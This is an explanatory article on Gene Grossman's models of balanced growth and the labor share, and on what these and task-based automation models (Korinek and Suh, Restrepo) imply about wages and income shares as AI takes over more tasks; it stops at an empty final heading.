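# What Gene Grossman's models of growth and the labor share imply for automation by AI

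## What do Grossman's models try to explain, and what has he said about automation?

Gene Grossman is an economist who studies trade and growth. He has been on the Princeton faculty since 1980, according to the university's *Biography*. He built models of economic growth with Elhanan Helpman of Harvard, Ezra Oberfield of Princeton and Thomas Sampson of the London School of Economics. In these models, workers keep a constant share of national income even though machines improve indefinitely.

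Grossman and his co-authors developed the models to explain why the division of income between workers and the owners of capital hardly changed during the twentieth century, even though machines became far cheaper and better. The models are not about AI, but this stability is an obvious point of comparison for anyone who fears that AI will push workers' share of income toward zero.

### Income shares and the elasticity of substitution

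The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, including the return to their education. In these models the rest, called the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital. How more machines affect the two shares depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when relative prices change. It equals the percentage change in firms' ratio of capital to labor divided by the percentage change in the ratio of wages to the cost of capital that causes it.

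Suppose workers receive two thirds of income and owners of capital one third, so that capital earns 50 cents for every dollar of wages. If the number of machines per worker doubles, firms will rent them all only if the rent falls relative to the wage. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms find it hard to use more machines without more workers, so the rent relative to the wage has to fall to a quarter of its old level. With twice as many machines at a quarter of the relative rent, capital earns 25 cents for every dollar of wages, and its share of income drops from 33% to 20%.

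| Elasticity | Relative rent after machines per worker double | Capital share | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% of old level | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% of old level | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 71% of old level | 41% | 59% |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, the two are complements, and more capital relative to labor lowers capital's share of income. When the elasticity is above 1, more capital raises that share. At exactly 1, the fall in capital's price cancels the rise in its quantity, so the shares don't change. Economists call a production function with this property Cobb-Douglas.

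Capital-augmenting progress makes machines more productive. Doubling their productivity has the same effect on labor's and capital's shares of income as doubling their number. Some of this progress comes from using existing capital better. The rest, called capital-embodied progress, comes from new equipment and shows up as falling equipment prices once statisticians adjust for quality. Labor-augmenting progress has the same effect as adding workers.

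### A puzzle about balanced growth

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years, and the ratio of capital to output has stayed nearly constant. Income shares were very stable from 1945 to about 2000. These facts suggest balanced growth, a path on which output, consumption and capital grow at constant rates and income shares do not change. But Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2017) also note in *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* that the price of equipment relative to consumption goods, adjusted for quality, fell by 3.8% a year from 1947 to 2013, to less than a tenth of its starting level.

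The two sets of facts conflict because of a theorem that the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961. If population grows at a given rate and people do not acquire more schooling, balanced growth with constant shares is possible only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is exactly 1 or there is no capital-augmenting progress.

1. Firms make new machines out of the economy's output. On a balanced path the value of the capital stock therefore grows as fast as output. If machines also get cheaper every year, their quantity grows faster than output, by the rate at which the price falls.
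2. Better use of existing machines comes on top of that. Effective capital, meaning machines weighted by their productivity, thus grows at the rate of output plus the total rate of capital-augmenting progress.
3. Output growth is an average of the growth of effective capital and the growth of effective labor, weighted by their income shares. If effective capital grows faster than output, effective labor must grow more slowly.
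4. Effective capital then becomes ever more plentiful relative to effective labor. Unless the elasticity is exactly 1, the shares move year after year, and growth is not balanced.

Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital-augmenting progress runs at 2%, and capital starts with a third of income. Effective capital then grows by 5% a year and effective labor by only 2%. If that gap persisted, effective capital per unit of effective labor would double in about 23 years. With an elasticity of 0.5, the capital share would fall from 33% to 20% in that time, as in the table.

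Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. On standard assumptions, decades of better and cheaper equipment should therefore have raised the labor share steadily, the opposite of what people usually fear from machines. Grossman and his co-authors asked why it had not risen.

Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones had earlier tried to explain why inventors would direct their efforts so that all progress ended up labor-augmenting. Progress of that kind satisfies the theorem but leaves the falling price of equipment unexplained. Grossman and colleagues accept both the falling price and the low elasticity, but they drop the assumption that the supply of effective labor does not depend on machines. In their models, better machines raise the return to schooling, so people get more of it, and the extra skill pushes the capital share back up.

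### The 2022 review and the word "automation"

The paper was meant to explain a stable labor share, but by the time it appeared, the US share had been falling since about 2000. The paper left open whether this was a passing fluctuation, a move to a new stable level or a permanent break. Grossman and Oberfield (2022) later surveyed research on the fall in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*. They put the drop in the official series for US nonfarm business at about 8 percentage points from its 1950s peak, most of it after 2000.

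The measured size of the fall depends on definitions. One study that Grossman and Oberfield cite attributes about a third of it to how the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides self-employed people's income between labor and capital. Other studies find that labor's share of net income, which subtracts the wear and tear on capital, is still within its historical range. Grossman and Oberfield still treat the decline since the 1970s and 1980s as real, at least in the United States.

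Grossman and Oberfield's main statement about automation is an objection to how economists use the word. Some use it to mean that firms use more machines, others that firms adopt new kinds of technology. Grossman and Oberfield find the first usage especially troublesome because firms choose how many machines to use. A warehouse that buys more conveyor belts is responding to some change, perhaps a lower price for belts or a higher wage for packers, and economists should look for that cause. Even the choice of technique can be a response of this kind. Task models, in which output is made up of many tasks that people or machines perform, use the word more narrowly to mean that machines become able to do a task that only people could do before.

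They also don't accept that robots must be fundamentally different from older machines. Robots may replace low-skilled workers directly, but a type of capital that closely substitutes for low-skilled labor can still complement the workforce as a whole if it makes skilled workers sufficiently more productive. In that case, they argue, the labor share can remain stable in the long run as capital gets cheaper, provided that people acquire the skills.

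### Why comparisons across firms can mislead

Much of the evidence that technology has lowered the labor share comes from comparing firms, industries or regions with one another. Typically a researcher asks whether the share fell further where firms installed more robots. Grossman and Oberfield argue that the answer says little about the national labor share, because such comparisons hold the wage fixed. They split the effect of any new technology in two:

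change in ln(labor share ÷ capital share) = shift in relative demand at fixed prices + (σ − 1) × change in ln(r ÷ w)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, r is the cost of renting capital, and w is the wage. All the firms in an economy face much the same r and w, so the last term cancels when a researcher compares one firm with another.

Suppose a technology makes every worker 10% more productive, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5. At the old wage, a firm that adopts the technology needs fewer workers, and its labor income falls by about 5% relative to its capital income. Comparing this firm with those that did not adopt would seem to show that progress hurts labor. But if the whole economy adopts the technology, the wage rises by 10%, while in the long run saving and investment bring the return on capital back to its original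 level. The higher wage raises labor income by about 5% relative to capital income, which offsets the initial fall and leaves labor's share of national income unchanged. Only progress that is not purely labor-augmenting can change the national share in the long run.

Grossman and Oberfield apply this to a 2018 estimate by David Autor and Anna Salomons, who had data on industries in 19 countries from 1970 to 2007. They had no direct measure of automation, so they used the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) that an industry shared across rich countries. Labor's share fell more in industries where productivity grew faster. Counting both direct and indirect effects, Autor and Salomons estimated that automation had lowered the labor share by about 10%, or 7 percentage points from an average starting share of 67%.

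Their regression of the labor share on productivity growth gave a coefficient of −0.579. If all progress had been labor-augmenting, the formula above gives a coefficient of (σ − 1) divided by the labor share, or −0.54 when both σ and the labor share are about 0.65. The estimate is therefore close to the value expected if technology had no long-run effect on the national labor share.

The match is suggestive, but the prediction depends on the assumed elasticity. It would be −0.77 at an elasticity of 0.5 and −0.31 at 0.8. The prediction also assumes that the supply of capital adjusts fully in the long run. The criticism means that industry comparisons show much less about the national labor share than they seemed to, but it does not establish that automation had no effect on that share. Studies of local labor markets come somewhat closer to measuring the economy-wide effect, because local wages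 can adjust. The review cites a study of Germany by Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors, which found that labor shares in places more exposed to robots fell relative to those elsewhere.

### Too many explanations, and a guarded optimism

Technology is one of several proposed explanations for the fall in labor's share of income. Economists also blame trade with China, the market power of large firms, the decline of unions and the aging of the workforce. Grossman and Oberfield add up the published estimates and get a total that is easily three or four times the actual fall. One study attributes most of the US decline to rising concentration among firms and another attributes 59% of the decline since 1980 to aging, so those two causes would add up to more than the whole decline.

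They offer two reasons. The first is that many studies measure different consequences of the same underlying change. For example, cheaper computers lead firms to replace workers and also favor large firms, which then charge higher markups, and separate papers count each effect in full. The second is that economists who set out to explain a decline look for forces that lower the labor share, and may abandon work on forces that raise it.

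Grossman and Oberfield note in their review that some economists fear the labor share might fall to zero, but they are "more sanguine." They argue that something must have been pulling the share back, because it stayed stable for more than a century even though many forces could have moved it and shares within single industries often changed a great deal.

They admit that nobody has firmly established what kept the shares of income going to labor and capital fairly stable. An elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of exactly 1 would do it, but the evidence seems to reject that. Inventors may concentrate on saving whichever input has become expensive, as Acemoglu has proposed. New tasks for people may offset the automation of old ones. Parents may have more children when they expect wages to be high, and people may stay in school longer when skill pays better, as in Grossman's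 own models. According to the review, all of these models need delicate conditions to keep the shares exactly constant, but such forces could keep them within a fairly narrow range.

This is an inference from a long record, and it depends on the assumption that whatever stabilized the share in the past will also work on new technology. Such forces also act slowly, which makes the optimism hard to test. In a column about the review, Grossman and Oberfield took some comfort from the share's modest recovery from a low of about 56% in 2013 to about 58% in 2020. But Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that the US share was at a record low by September 2026.

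### What Grossman has written about AI

According to the same column, however, recent advances in information technology and AI "might be more capital-biased" than earlier progress. If so, the wage adjustment that protects the labor share under labor-augmenting progress would no longer fully protect it.

Grossman's most direct statements on AI are in *Robots and AI* (Ing and Grossman 2023), a book he edited with Lili Yan Ing, an economist at a research institute for Southeast and East Asia. Ing and Grossman expect industrial robots equipped with AI to take over a range of production tasks and displace the workers who do them. They expect skilled workers to gain relative to less skilled workers. They write that automation has "undoubtedly contributed" to the fall in the labor share, and cite the 2022 review in support. Their claim is stronger than the review's conclusion that economists still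 don't have a good understanding of why the share fell.

These passages are mostly about robots on production lines, but one chapter that Ing and Grossman summarize treats AI separately, as a substitute for high-skilled labor. Its simulations predict that better AI would narrow wage inequality in most countries, while better robots would widen it. The introduction cites the 2022 review as forthcoming, so Grossman almost certainly wrote it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

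He appears to have published nothing since then on generative AI. In a July 2025 interview on tariffs, PKU Financial Review's *Gene M. Grossman* (2025), he said that most of the production that trade protection brings back to the United States would be automated, but he did not mention AI. Any conclusion about AI from his growth models is therefore an inference from their equations rather than a position he has taken.

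## How can labor's share hold steady while machines keep improving?

In Grossman's models, better machines lower the capital share, but the extra schooling that follows raises it again because educated workers use more equipment. Schooling therefore takes away the gain in labor's share that better machines would otherwise bring. *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* shows when the two effects cancel exactly.

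### Why the usual treatment of education fails

Economists usually measure human capital in efficiency units. A graduate might count as 1.5 workers who have no degree, so more schooling has the same effect as a larger workforce. Grossman and colleagues prove that human capital measured this way does not offer a way around Uzawa's theorem, even though it could let effective labor grow as fast as effective capital.

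In the earlier example, output grows by 3% a year and capital-augmenting progress runs at 2%, so effective capital grows by 5%. If schooling raises the growth of effective labor to 5% as well, output also grows by 5%, because it is made from these two inputs. But investment grows in line with output, so capital now grows by 5% and effective capital by 7%. However fast people learn, effective capital grows two percentage points faster than output, and the income shares keep moving unless the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is exactly 1.

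Measuring labor in efficiency units also removes the incentive to study more as machines improve. If a graduate is always worth 1.5 other workers, more machines raise both wages by the same percentage. For shares to stay constant, more capital must raise the marginal product of schooling by proportionally more than that of raw labor. The 2017 model builds this capital-skill complementarity into its production function.

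### The 2017 model

Output in the model is

Y = F(Dᵃ × AK, D⁻ᵇ × BL)

- AK is effective capital: the quantity of machines, K, times their productivity, A.
- BL is the labor that people supply, L, times the technology that augments it, B.
- D is the share of people's time left for work after schooling, so it falls as schooling rises.
- a and b are positive constants that govern how schooling changes the usefulness of capital and labor.

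The elasticity of substitution between the two terms in F is below 1, and doubling both doubles output.

Schooling makes machines more useful, even though it seems to make them less productive because Dᵃ shrinks as people study more. Grossman and colleagues show why by rewriting the same function in terms of "brains and brawn," both of which each worker supplies. Brawn does one task alone, while brains and machines do another together and cannot easily replace each other. The two tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, with weights a/(a + b) on brawn and b/(a + b) on the task that uses machines. Because schooling makes brains more productive, the machines that work with them become more useful.

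In the simplest version of the model, each person lives for only an instant and divides it between school and work. Someone who gives up 1% of their working time for school raises their hourly wage by this percentage:

b − a × (capital share ÷ labor share)

People keep adding schooling until the gain falls to 1%, where it just covers the lost time. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives

capital share = (b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

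The expression also shows why the shares are stable. If better machines push the capital share below this level, the wage gain from schooling rises above 1%. People then study more, which raises the demand for capital until its share recovers.

Once the economy is on its balanced path, output per person grows at

labor-augmenting progress + ((b − 1) ÷ a) × capital-augmenting progress

and working time shrinks each year by the rate of capital-augmenting progress divided by a.

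Suppose a = 1 and b = 1.5, with labor-augmenting progress of 1% a year and capital-augmenting progress of 2%. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not the authors' calibration. The capital share is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. Output per person grows by 1% + 0.5 × 2% = 2% a year, and working time shrinks by 2% a year.

Effective capital per person grows by 4% a year, with 2% from output growth and 2% from better or cheaper machines. Effective brawn per person shrinks by 1%, because technology adds 1% and shorter working time subtracts 2%. Effective brains per person would also shrink by 1%, but schooling adds 5%, so they grow by 4%, as fast as effective capital. The task that uses machines has a weight of 0.6 and brawn a weight of 0.4, so output per person grows by 0.6 × 4% − 0.4 × 1% = 2%.

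Workers thus keep two thirds of income while working less and less. If working time falls 2% a year, it halves about every 35 years, and after a century it is about 13% of its starting level. This is not believable as a literal forecast. In a second version of the model, people choose an occupation instead. Some spend a fixed part of their lives training as managers, and the rest go straight into production work. More capital raises managers' pay relative to that of production workers, so more people train, until lifetime earnings in the two occupations are equal again. The capital share follows the same formula, but now the ratio of managers' hours to production workers' hours has to rise forever.

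### How special is the balance?

One could object that the two effects cancel only because Grossman and colleagues chose a function that makes them cancel. They admit that "knife-edge restrictions are required to maintain the balance." But they also prove that, within their framework, the technology must behave like their function along any path where schooling keeps rising, capital-augmenting progress continues and the capital share stays constant.

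They reply that every model of balanced growth needs restrictions of this kind. As wages rise, people want to work more because each hour pays better, and less because they are richer. Standard growth models assume preferences under which these two effects cancel exactly, and few economists object. They argue that the new function is no more restrictive, and it still allows a range of elasticities between capital and labor and between capital and schooling.

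That is a fair defense of the method, but it does not show that the actual economy fits the function. The case that the two forces oppose each other is much stronger than the case that they cancel exactly. If capital and skill were somewhat less or more complementary than the function requires, the labor share would drift, though more slowly than if schooling did not respond.

Something other than schooling could also explain balanced growth with cheaper machines. In *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, Casey and Horii (2024) proved that balanced growth can coexist with capital-augmenting progress if the economy has a third input and capital's elasticity of substitution with at least one other input is exactly 1. This is also a knife-edge condition, but it does not require schooling to rise forever.

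### Why faster progress raises the labor share in the 2021 model

The 2017 formula for the capital share does not include the pace of progress, so workers in the example would still get two thirds of income whether machines improved by 2% or 20% a year. The formula omits it because the model assumes that lives last only an instant, so nobody has to wait for schooling to pay off. *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2021) gives people longer lives. People in this model study full time until they reach a target level of skill, then work while studying part time because the target keeps rising.

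Schooling is now an investment, so it depends on the interest rate. When progress speeds up, people expect to be richer later and want to spend more today, so the interest rate has to rise to keep them saving. How far it rises depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between years when the interest rate changes. If the elasticity is 0.5, each extra percentage point of income growth raises the interest rate by two points.

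A higher interest rate makes school less attractive, because the costs come now and the higher wages come later. Faster wage growth makes school more attractive. When the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is below 1, as the authors believe the evidence shows, the interest rate has the larger effect in the long run. People then acquire less skill for any given state of technology. Firms want less capital as a result, and the capital share settles at a lower level. Progress has this effect whether it augments capital or labor.

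This can happen without schooling growing more slowly. Faster capital-augmenting progress makes the target rise faster but also leaves it further behind the technology.

The long-run shares follow from equation 18 of the paper:

capital share ÷ labor share = (b − λ)/a − [(η − 1)(γL + γK(b − λ)/a) + ρ + ν − λ] ÷ (a − γK)

Here γK and γL are the rates of capital-augmenting and labor-augmenting progress, λ is the birth rate, and ν is the death rate. The discount rate ρ measures people's impatience, and η is 1 divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The constants a and b play the same roles as before, but they now apply to years of schooling, so their values cannot be compared with those in the 2017 example.

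The table below uses a = 0.25, b = 0.20, a birth rate of 0.03, a death rate of 0.015, a discount rate of 0.02, η = 2 and labor-augmenting progress of 1%. These values are also illustrative, not the paper's calibration.

| Capital-augmenting progress | Growth of income per person | Interest rate | Wage gain required from one more year of school | Extra full-time schooling per birth year | Labor share |
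|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 0.09 years | 64% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% | 0.14 years | 66% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 17.6% | 16.8% | 0.67 years | 89% |

In the top row, people born a year later stay in school about a month longer, close to the historical US pace used in the paper's calibration. In the bottom row, people born a year later stay in school eight months longer, and workers spend 40% of their time studying.

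Above roughly 11%, no balanced path exists. With b = 0.20, one more year of school can raise wages by at most about 20%, and the interest rate would be so high that people would demand a larger raise than that to stay in school. The formula would then give a negative capital share, and we can't use it to predict what would happen to workers in such an economy.

### What a productivity slowdown would do

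Grossman and his co-authors were interested in the opposite case, since productivity growth has slowed in many countries and slower progress lowers the labor share in their model. They first made this argument in a 2017 working paper, *The Productivity Slowdown and the Declining Labor Share*, and summarized it in a 2018 VoxEU column, *The productivity slowdown and labor's income share*. In their preferred estimates, a one-percentage-point slowdown in annual growth lowers the labor share by 4.6 points if labor-augmenting progress slows, and by 5.9 points if capital-augmenting progress does. They put the actual US decline at five or six points and concluded that the slowdown could explain between half and all of it.

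The journal version of the paper gave much smaller estimates. Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2020), in *Online Appendix for “Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares”*, started from a labor share of 65%. In their central case, the same slowdown lowered the share by 2.3 percentage points if it was in labor-augmenting progress and by 2.8 points if it was in capital-augmenting progress. Under other assumptions about the mix of progress, the share fell by 1.5 to 4 points.

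The size of the effect depends heavily on a, which Grossman and his coauthors had "no firm basis" for choosing. They could not estimate it from data on a single economy over time, because such data cannot separate the bias of technical progress from the way firms substitute between inputs. In what they call a crude attempt, they instead used differences in wage growth and labor shares across US states and industries, and estimated a at 0.19. The central case is also awkward because it requires the technology workers use to get slightly worse every year. If labor-augmenting progress alone is to slow productivity growth by a full percentage point, it has to fall from 0.8% a year to −0.2%.

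With those central values for a and the other parameters, equation 18 has no balanced path once capital-augmenting progress exceeds about 7% a year. The illustration above therefore allows a balanced path at faster rates of progress than the paper's own calibration does.

Some historical evidence is consistent with the model. Grossman and colleagues cite a study of the United States, Britain and France since the late 1800s, which found long cycles in which the labor share tended to be higher when income per person grew faster. This correlation does not show that schooling or interest rates were responsible.

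Comparisons between regions would not show how faster capital-augmenting progress affects the national labor share, because in the model the regional and national effects go in opposite directions. A single state is too small to move the national interest rate. In the illustration above, if capital-augmenting progress rose from 2% to 3% in one state only, that state's labor share would fall from 64% to 63%. If it rose everywhere, the interest rate would rise too, and the labor share would increase to 66%.

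### If AI only makes capital better or cheaper

If AI only speeds up capital-augmenting progress, these equations imply that the labor share would not change in the 2017 model. Income would grow faster, and people would spend more of their time acquiring skill. In the 2021 model, the long-run labor share would rise. In the illustration, an extra percentage point of progress raises it from 64% to 66% and increases wage growth from 2.6% to 3.4% a year.

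This conclusion depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor staying below 1. If it were above 1, the extra schooling would add to a rise in the capital share instead of offsetting a fall. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated an elasticity above 1 by comparing countries where investment goods became cheaper at different rates. Grossman and colleagues answer that this estimate leaves out the growth of schooling, which was widespread in the countries studied. If people study more where capital gets cheaper, and skill raises the demand for capital, the comparison overestimates the elasticity. A survey of earlier research put the likely range at 0.4 to 0.6. The criticism is a good reason to doubt the high estimate, but all of these estimates predate modern AI.

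The conclusion also depends on AI raising the value of skill more than that of raw labor, but much less on how fast people can learn. If schools could not keep up with machines improving by 10% a year, the labor share in these models would rise even more, because extra skill is what restores capital's share. Growth would suffer, though, since firms would have more and more machines and too few people with the skills to use them.

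The 2021 paper notes in its closing remarks that many models of automation also feature capital-skill complementarity, and concludes that the spread of robots is bound to change how income is divided between skill groups. A steady or rising labor share is therefore compatible with large losses for some workers. The 2021 model cannot measure those losses because everyone in its workforce has the same skill.

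All of these calculations keep a and b the same however good the machines become. Better AI changes the economy's effective capital, but brawn is still a task only people do, and machines still need educated people to work with them.

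## What happens to labor's share and to growth as AI takes over more tasks?

Labor can never become unimportant in Grossman's models because of the form of the production function. Raw labor, the "brawn" of the 2017 model, has the same fixed weight in the 2021 function of Grossman and colleagues, so it always earns a ÷ (a + b) of income. With the illustrative values used above, a = 0.25 and b = 0.20, that fraction is 56%, and the other 44% goes to machines and skill. The labor share includes the return to skill as well, so it cannot fall below 56% however good or cheap machines become. With the paper's own central estimate of a, the minimum is about half.

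Grossman and his co-authors imposed this restriction for a different reason. If the capital share rose above b ÷ (a + b), another year of school would lower a worker's wage. Their models therefore assume that labor stays necessary and cannot show that it will. An AI that could do the work of raw labor would change the production function itself.

### A simple task model

Task models describe that kind of change. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a simple one to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. People can do all tasks in the model, and machines can do a fraction m of them. As long as machines are plentiful, firms use them for every task they can do, and people do the rest. Output is then

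Y = [m^(1/ε) × K^((ε − 1)/ε) + (1 − m)^(1/ε) × L^((ε − 1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε − 1))

Here K is effective capital, L is labor, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh assume that it is below 1, so the scarcest tasks hold back output. Dividing capital's income by labor's gives

capital share ÷ labor share = (m ÷ (1 − m))^(1/ε) × (K ÷ L)^((ε − 1)/ε)

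The capital share rises when machines become able to do more tasks (a higher m) and falls when they get cheaper or better at tasks they already do (a higher K). The table shows both effects for ε = 0.5, with output and wages set to 100 in the top row.

| Tasks machines can do | Effective capital per worker | Output | Wage | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| 50% | 4 | 120 | 144 | 20% |
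| 60% | 2 | 110 | 78 | 53% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 156 | 156 | 33% |

Doubling effective capital raises wages by more than output. Automating another tenth of all tasks, with no extra capital, raises output by 10% but cuts wages by 22%. If effective capital also rises to 4.5, wages grow as fast as output and the labor and capital shares end up where they started.

The labor share can hold steady without more schooling. In a task model, automation can push the capital share back up while everyone's skills stay the same.

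### How labor can keep a share of income

Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, as Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones proposed in 2019. Human tasks then become ever fewer but never run out. Each time their number halves, people can put twice as much work into each one, and those tasks also make up half as large a part of production. With ε = 0.5, the same workforce can then support four times as much output. Automation at this steady pace ends up working like labor-augmenting progress, the one kind that Uzawa's theorem allows. In the long run, output per person grows at

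fraction of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − ε)

which is 2% a year if the fraction is 1%.

Korinek and Suh call this their business-as-usual scenario. Output in their simulation grows by about 2% a year, and the labor share slips a little from its starting level of 66%. The decline has further to go, though. If households keep choosing their saving as they do in the simulation, the equations imply that the share settles at about 40%. (Korinek and Suh's own long-run formula gives 57%, but it fixes saving at 56% of output, the rate that suits an economy in which machines do everything.)

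New kinds of work can also protect the labor share. In a 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, inventors automate old tasks and also create new ones that people do better than machines. The labor share stays constant if they do both at the same pace. Automation partly corrects itself because it makes labor cheaper relative to capital, which makes it more profitable to invent tasks for people. But if capital is cheap enough in the long run, this correction fails and firms automate everything.

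Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks would help workers against AGI. They break work down into very small steps and argue that new jobs only recombine existing steps. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a goal, writing text, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If machines can do every step, they can do the new job from its first day. This objection is strong if AI can do all the steps, but much weaker if it still can't do a few of them.

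In a 2024 paper that combines automation with capital-embodied progress, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed that balanced growth is possible even when all progress is embodied in machines. Korinek and Suh's formula gives a rough idea of how much automation this requires. With a constant interest rate, the capital share stays constant if the share of tasks automated, m, grows each year by (1 − ε) times the rate of capital-augmenting progress. If that progress runs at 2% a year and ε is 0.5, m has to grow by 1% a year. Starting from m = 50%, that means automating 1% of the remaining tasks in the first year.

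Later, once machines can do 90% of tasks, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year offsets capital-augmenting progress of only about 0.2% a year. If machines still improved by 2% a year, the labor share would drift up toward 100%, because the few remaining human tasks would limit total output. In this simple version, the labor share stays stable in the long run only if machines improve ever more slowly at the tasks they already do.

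### When the labor share goes to zero

Under full automation, machines can do every task, so output is proportional to capital plus labor. People still earn what a machine doing the same work would earn, but labor's share of income falls because the number of machines keeps growing while the number of people doesn't.

Labor's share can also fall to zero while people still do some tasks, if automation outpaces investment. In Korinek and Suh's example, an economy that needed no labor could grow by 18% a year just by building more machines. The table shows what their equations imply for different speeds of automation.

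| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Long-run output growth | Long-run labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | About 40% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% | Zero |
| 20% | None | 18% | Zero |

With ε = 0.5, the long-run labor share is above zero as long as automation takes over no more than 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages rise forever but more slowly than output. Korinek and Suh's proposition gives the long-run labor share in this range as one, but this must be a mistake, because the labor share falls toward zero when wages grow more slowly than output.

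Wages collapse when machines can do so many tasks that labor is no longer scarce. Labor is scarce only while each human task gets less labor than each automated task gets capital. Beyond that point, some people have to compete with machines directly, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. With two units of effective capital per worker, this happens when machines can do two thirds of tasks; with ten units, it happens at 91%. The threshold does not depend on ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so even strong complementarity gives no protection beyond it. Strong complementarity can also make the fall steeper. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and ε = 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

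Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5 years, the range AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for AGI's arrival. In both cases wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster one. With their parameters, the wage ends up nearly two thirds below its starting level. In another simulation, AI quickly automates most tasks but leaves a long tail that is hard to automate. Wages collapse there too, but by about year nine the economy has built enough machines to make labor scarce again, and wages recover. A crash in wages would therefore not prove that labor had permanently lost its value.

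### Do workers end up poorer?

Wages can stay above zero even if labor's share of income falls to zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do any work given enough computation, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

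Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo writes only that much of today's work may never be. Even in jobs that people keep, the wage can't exceed the cost of the computation needed to replace the worker. If people in hospitality earned more than that, firms would automate hospitality. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labor's share of income goes to zero even if millions of people keep their present jobs.

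Labor's share can be no larger than people's fraction of all computing power, where each person counts as the amount of computation needed to replace them. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. If replacing a person takes about as much computation as a brain performs, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to match 8 billion people and lower this limit to one half. Because this is only an upper limit, it doesn't rule out a smaller labor share before then.

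Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If a few of them moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce what they used to. If that were more than they earn now, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

This result is compatible with the collapse of wages in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the two use different starting points. In Restrepo's proof, the economy before AGI has only human skill and no machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation also returns the wage to what people would earn without machines, but the fall is large because machines had raised wages far above that level, as they have for workers today. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if people need other scarce resources, because workers in the AGI-free zone would have to outbid the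 rest of the economy for land or energy.

Even if total wages rise, some workers may lose a great deal. If computing power is the main constraint, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can automate the last task that only a particular group of workers did, and their pay drops suddenly.

Neither model lets people respond by acquiring more skill, the most important force in Grossman's models. If Restrepo's model allowed this, someone who retrained for work that takes ten times as much computation could earn up to ten times as much. But the labor share would be preserved only if skill, measured by the computation the work takes, grew as fast as computing power. Schooling supports the labor share in Grossman's models because production with machines requires skilled people, which would no longer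 be true under full automation.

### When growth accelerates

Balanced growth in Grossman's models requires technology to keep improving. With full automation, the economy can grow at a constant rate without any further progress, because machines build more machines. The rate in Korinek and Suh's model is

(output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ η

where η is again 1 divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Their 18% comes from assuming that capital produces half its own value every year, loses 10% to wear, and belongs to people with a discount rate of 4% and an η of 2. If capital produced 60% of its value instead, growth would be 23%. A single improvement in technology therefore raises the growth rate permanently, and continuing improvement makes growth accelerate.

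Automating research has a more dramatic effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones suggested that it could produce infinite output in finite time, and Philip Trammell and Korinek proved this for a class of models in their 2023 survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In Korinek and Suh's version, growth explodes once

fraction of research automated > fraction of production not automated × difficulty of research

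The last term is 1 if past discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder, and larger if ideas get harder to find. If it is 3 and machines do 60% of research, growth explodes once machines do more than 80% of production. Growth can therefore explode without full automation, but this result assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. If tasks are complements, the work that machines can't do holds growth back much more.

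In Restrepo's model, by contrast, growth does not explode. When AI does all the science, output grows faster than computing power by a constant factor. The results differ because Korinek and Suh let people invest output in more machines, so better technology leads to more machines, which do more research. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so higher output does not speed it up. His model would also produce an explosion if people could invest output in computers without limit. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on how fast people can build chips, data centers and power plants.

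Scarce natural resources could limit growth in either case. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10% of income, growth eventually stops, even in the business-as-usual scenario. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce.

### Would people still pay for human work?

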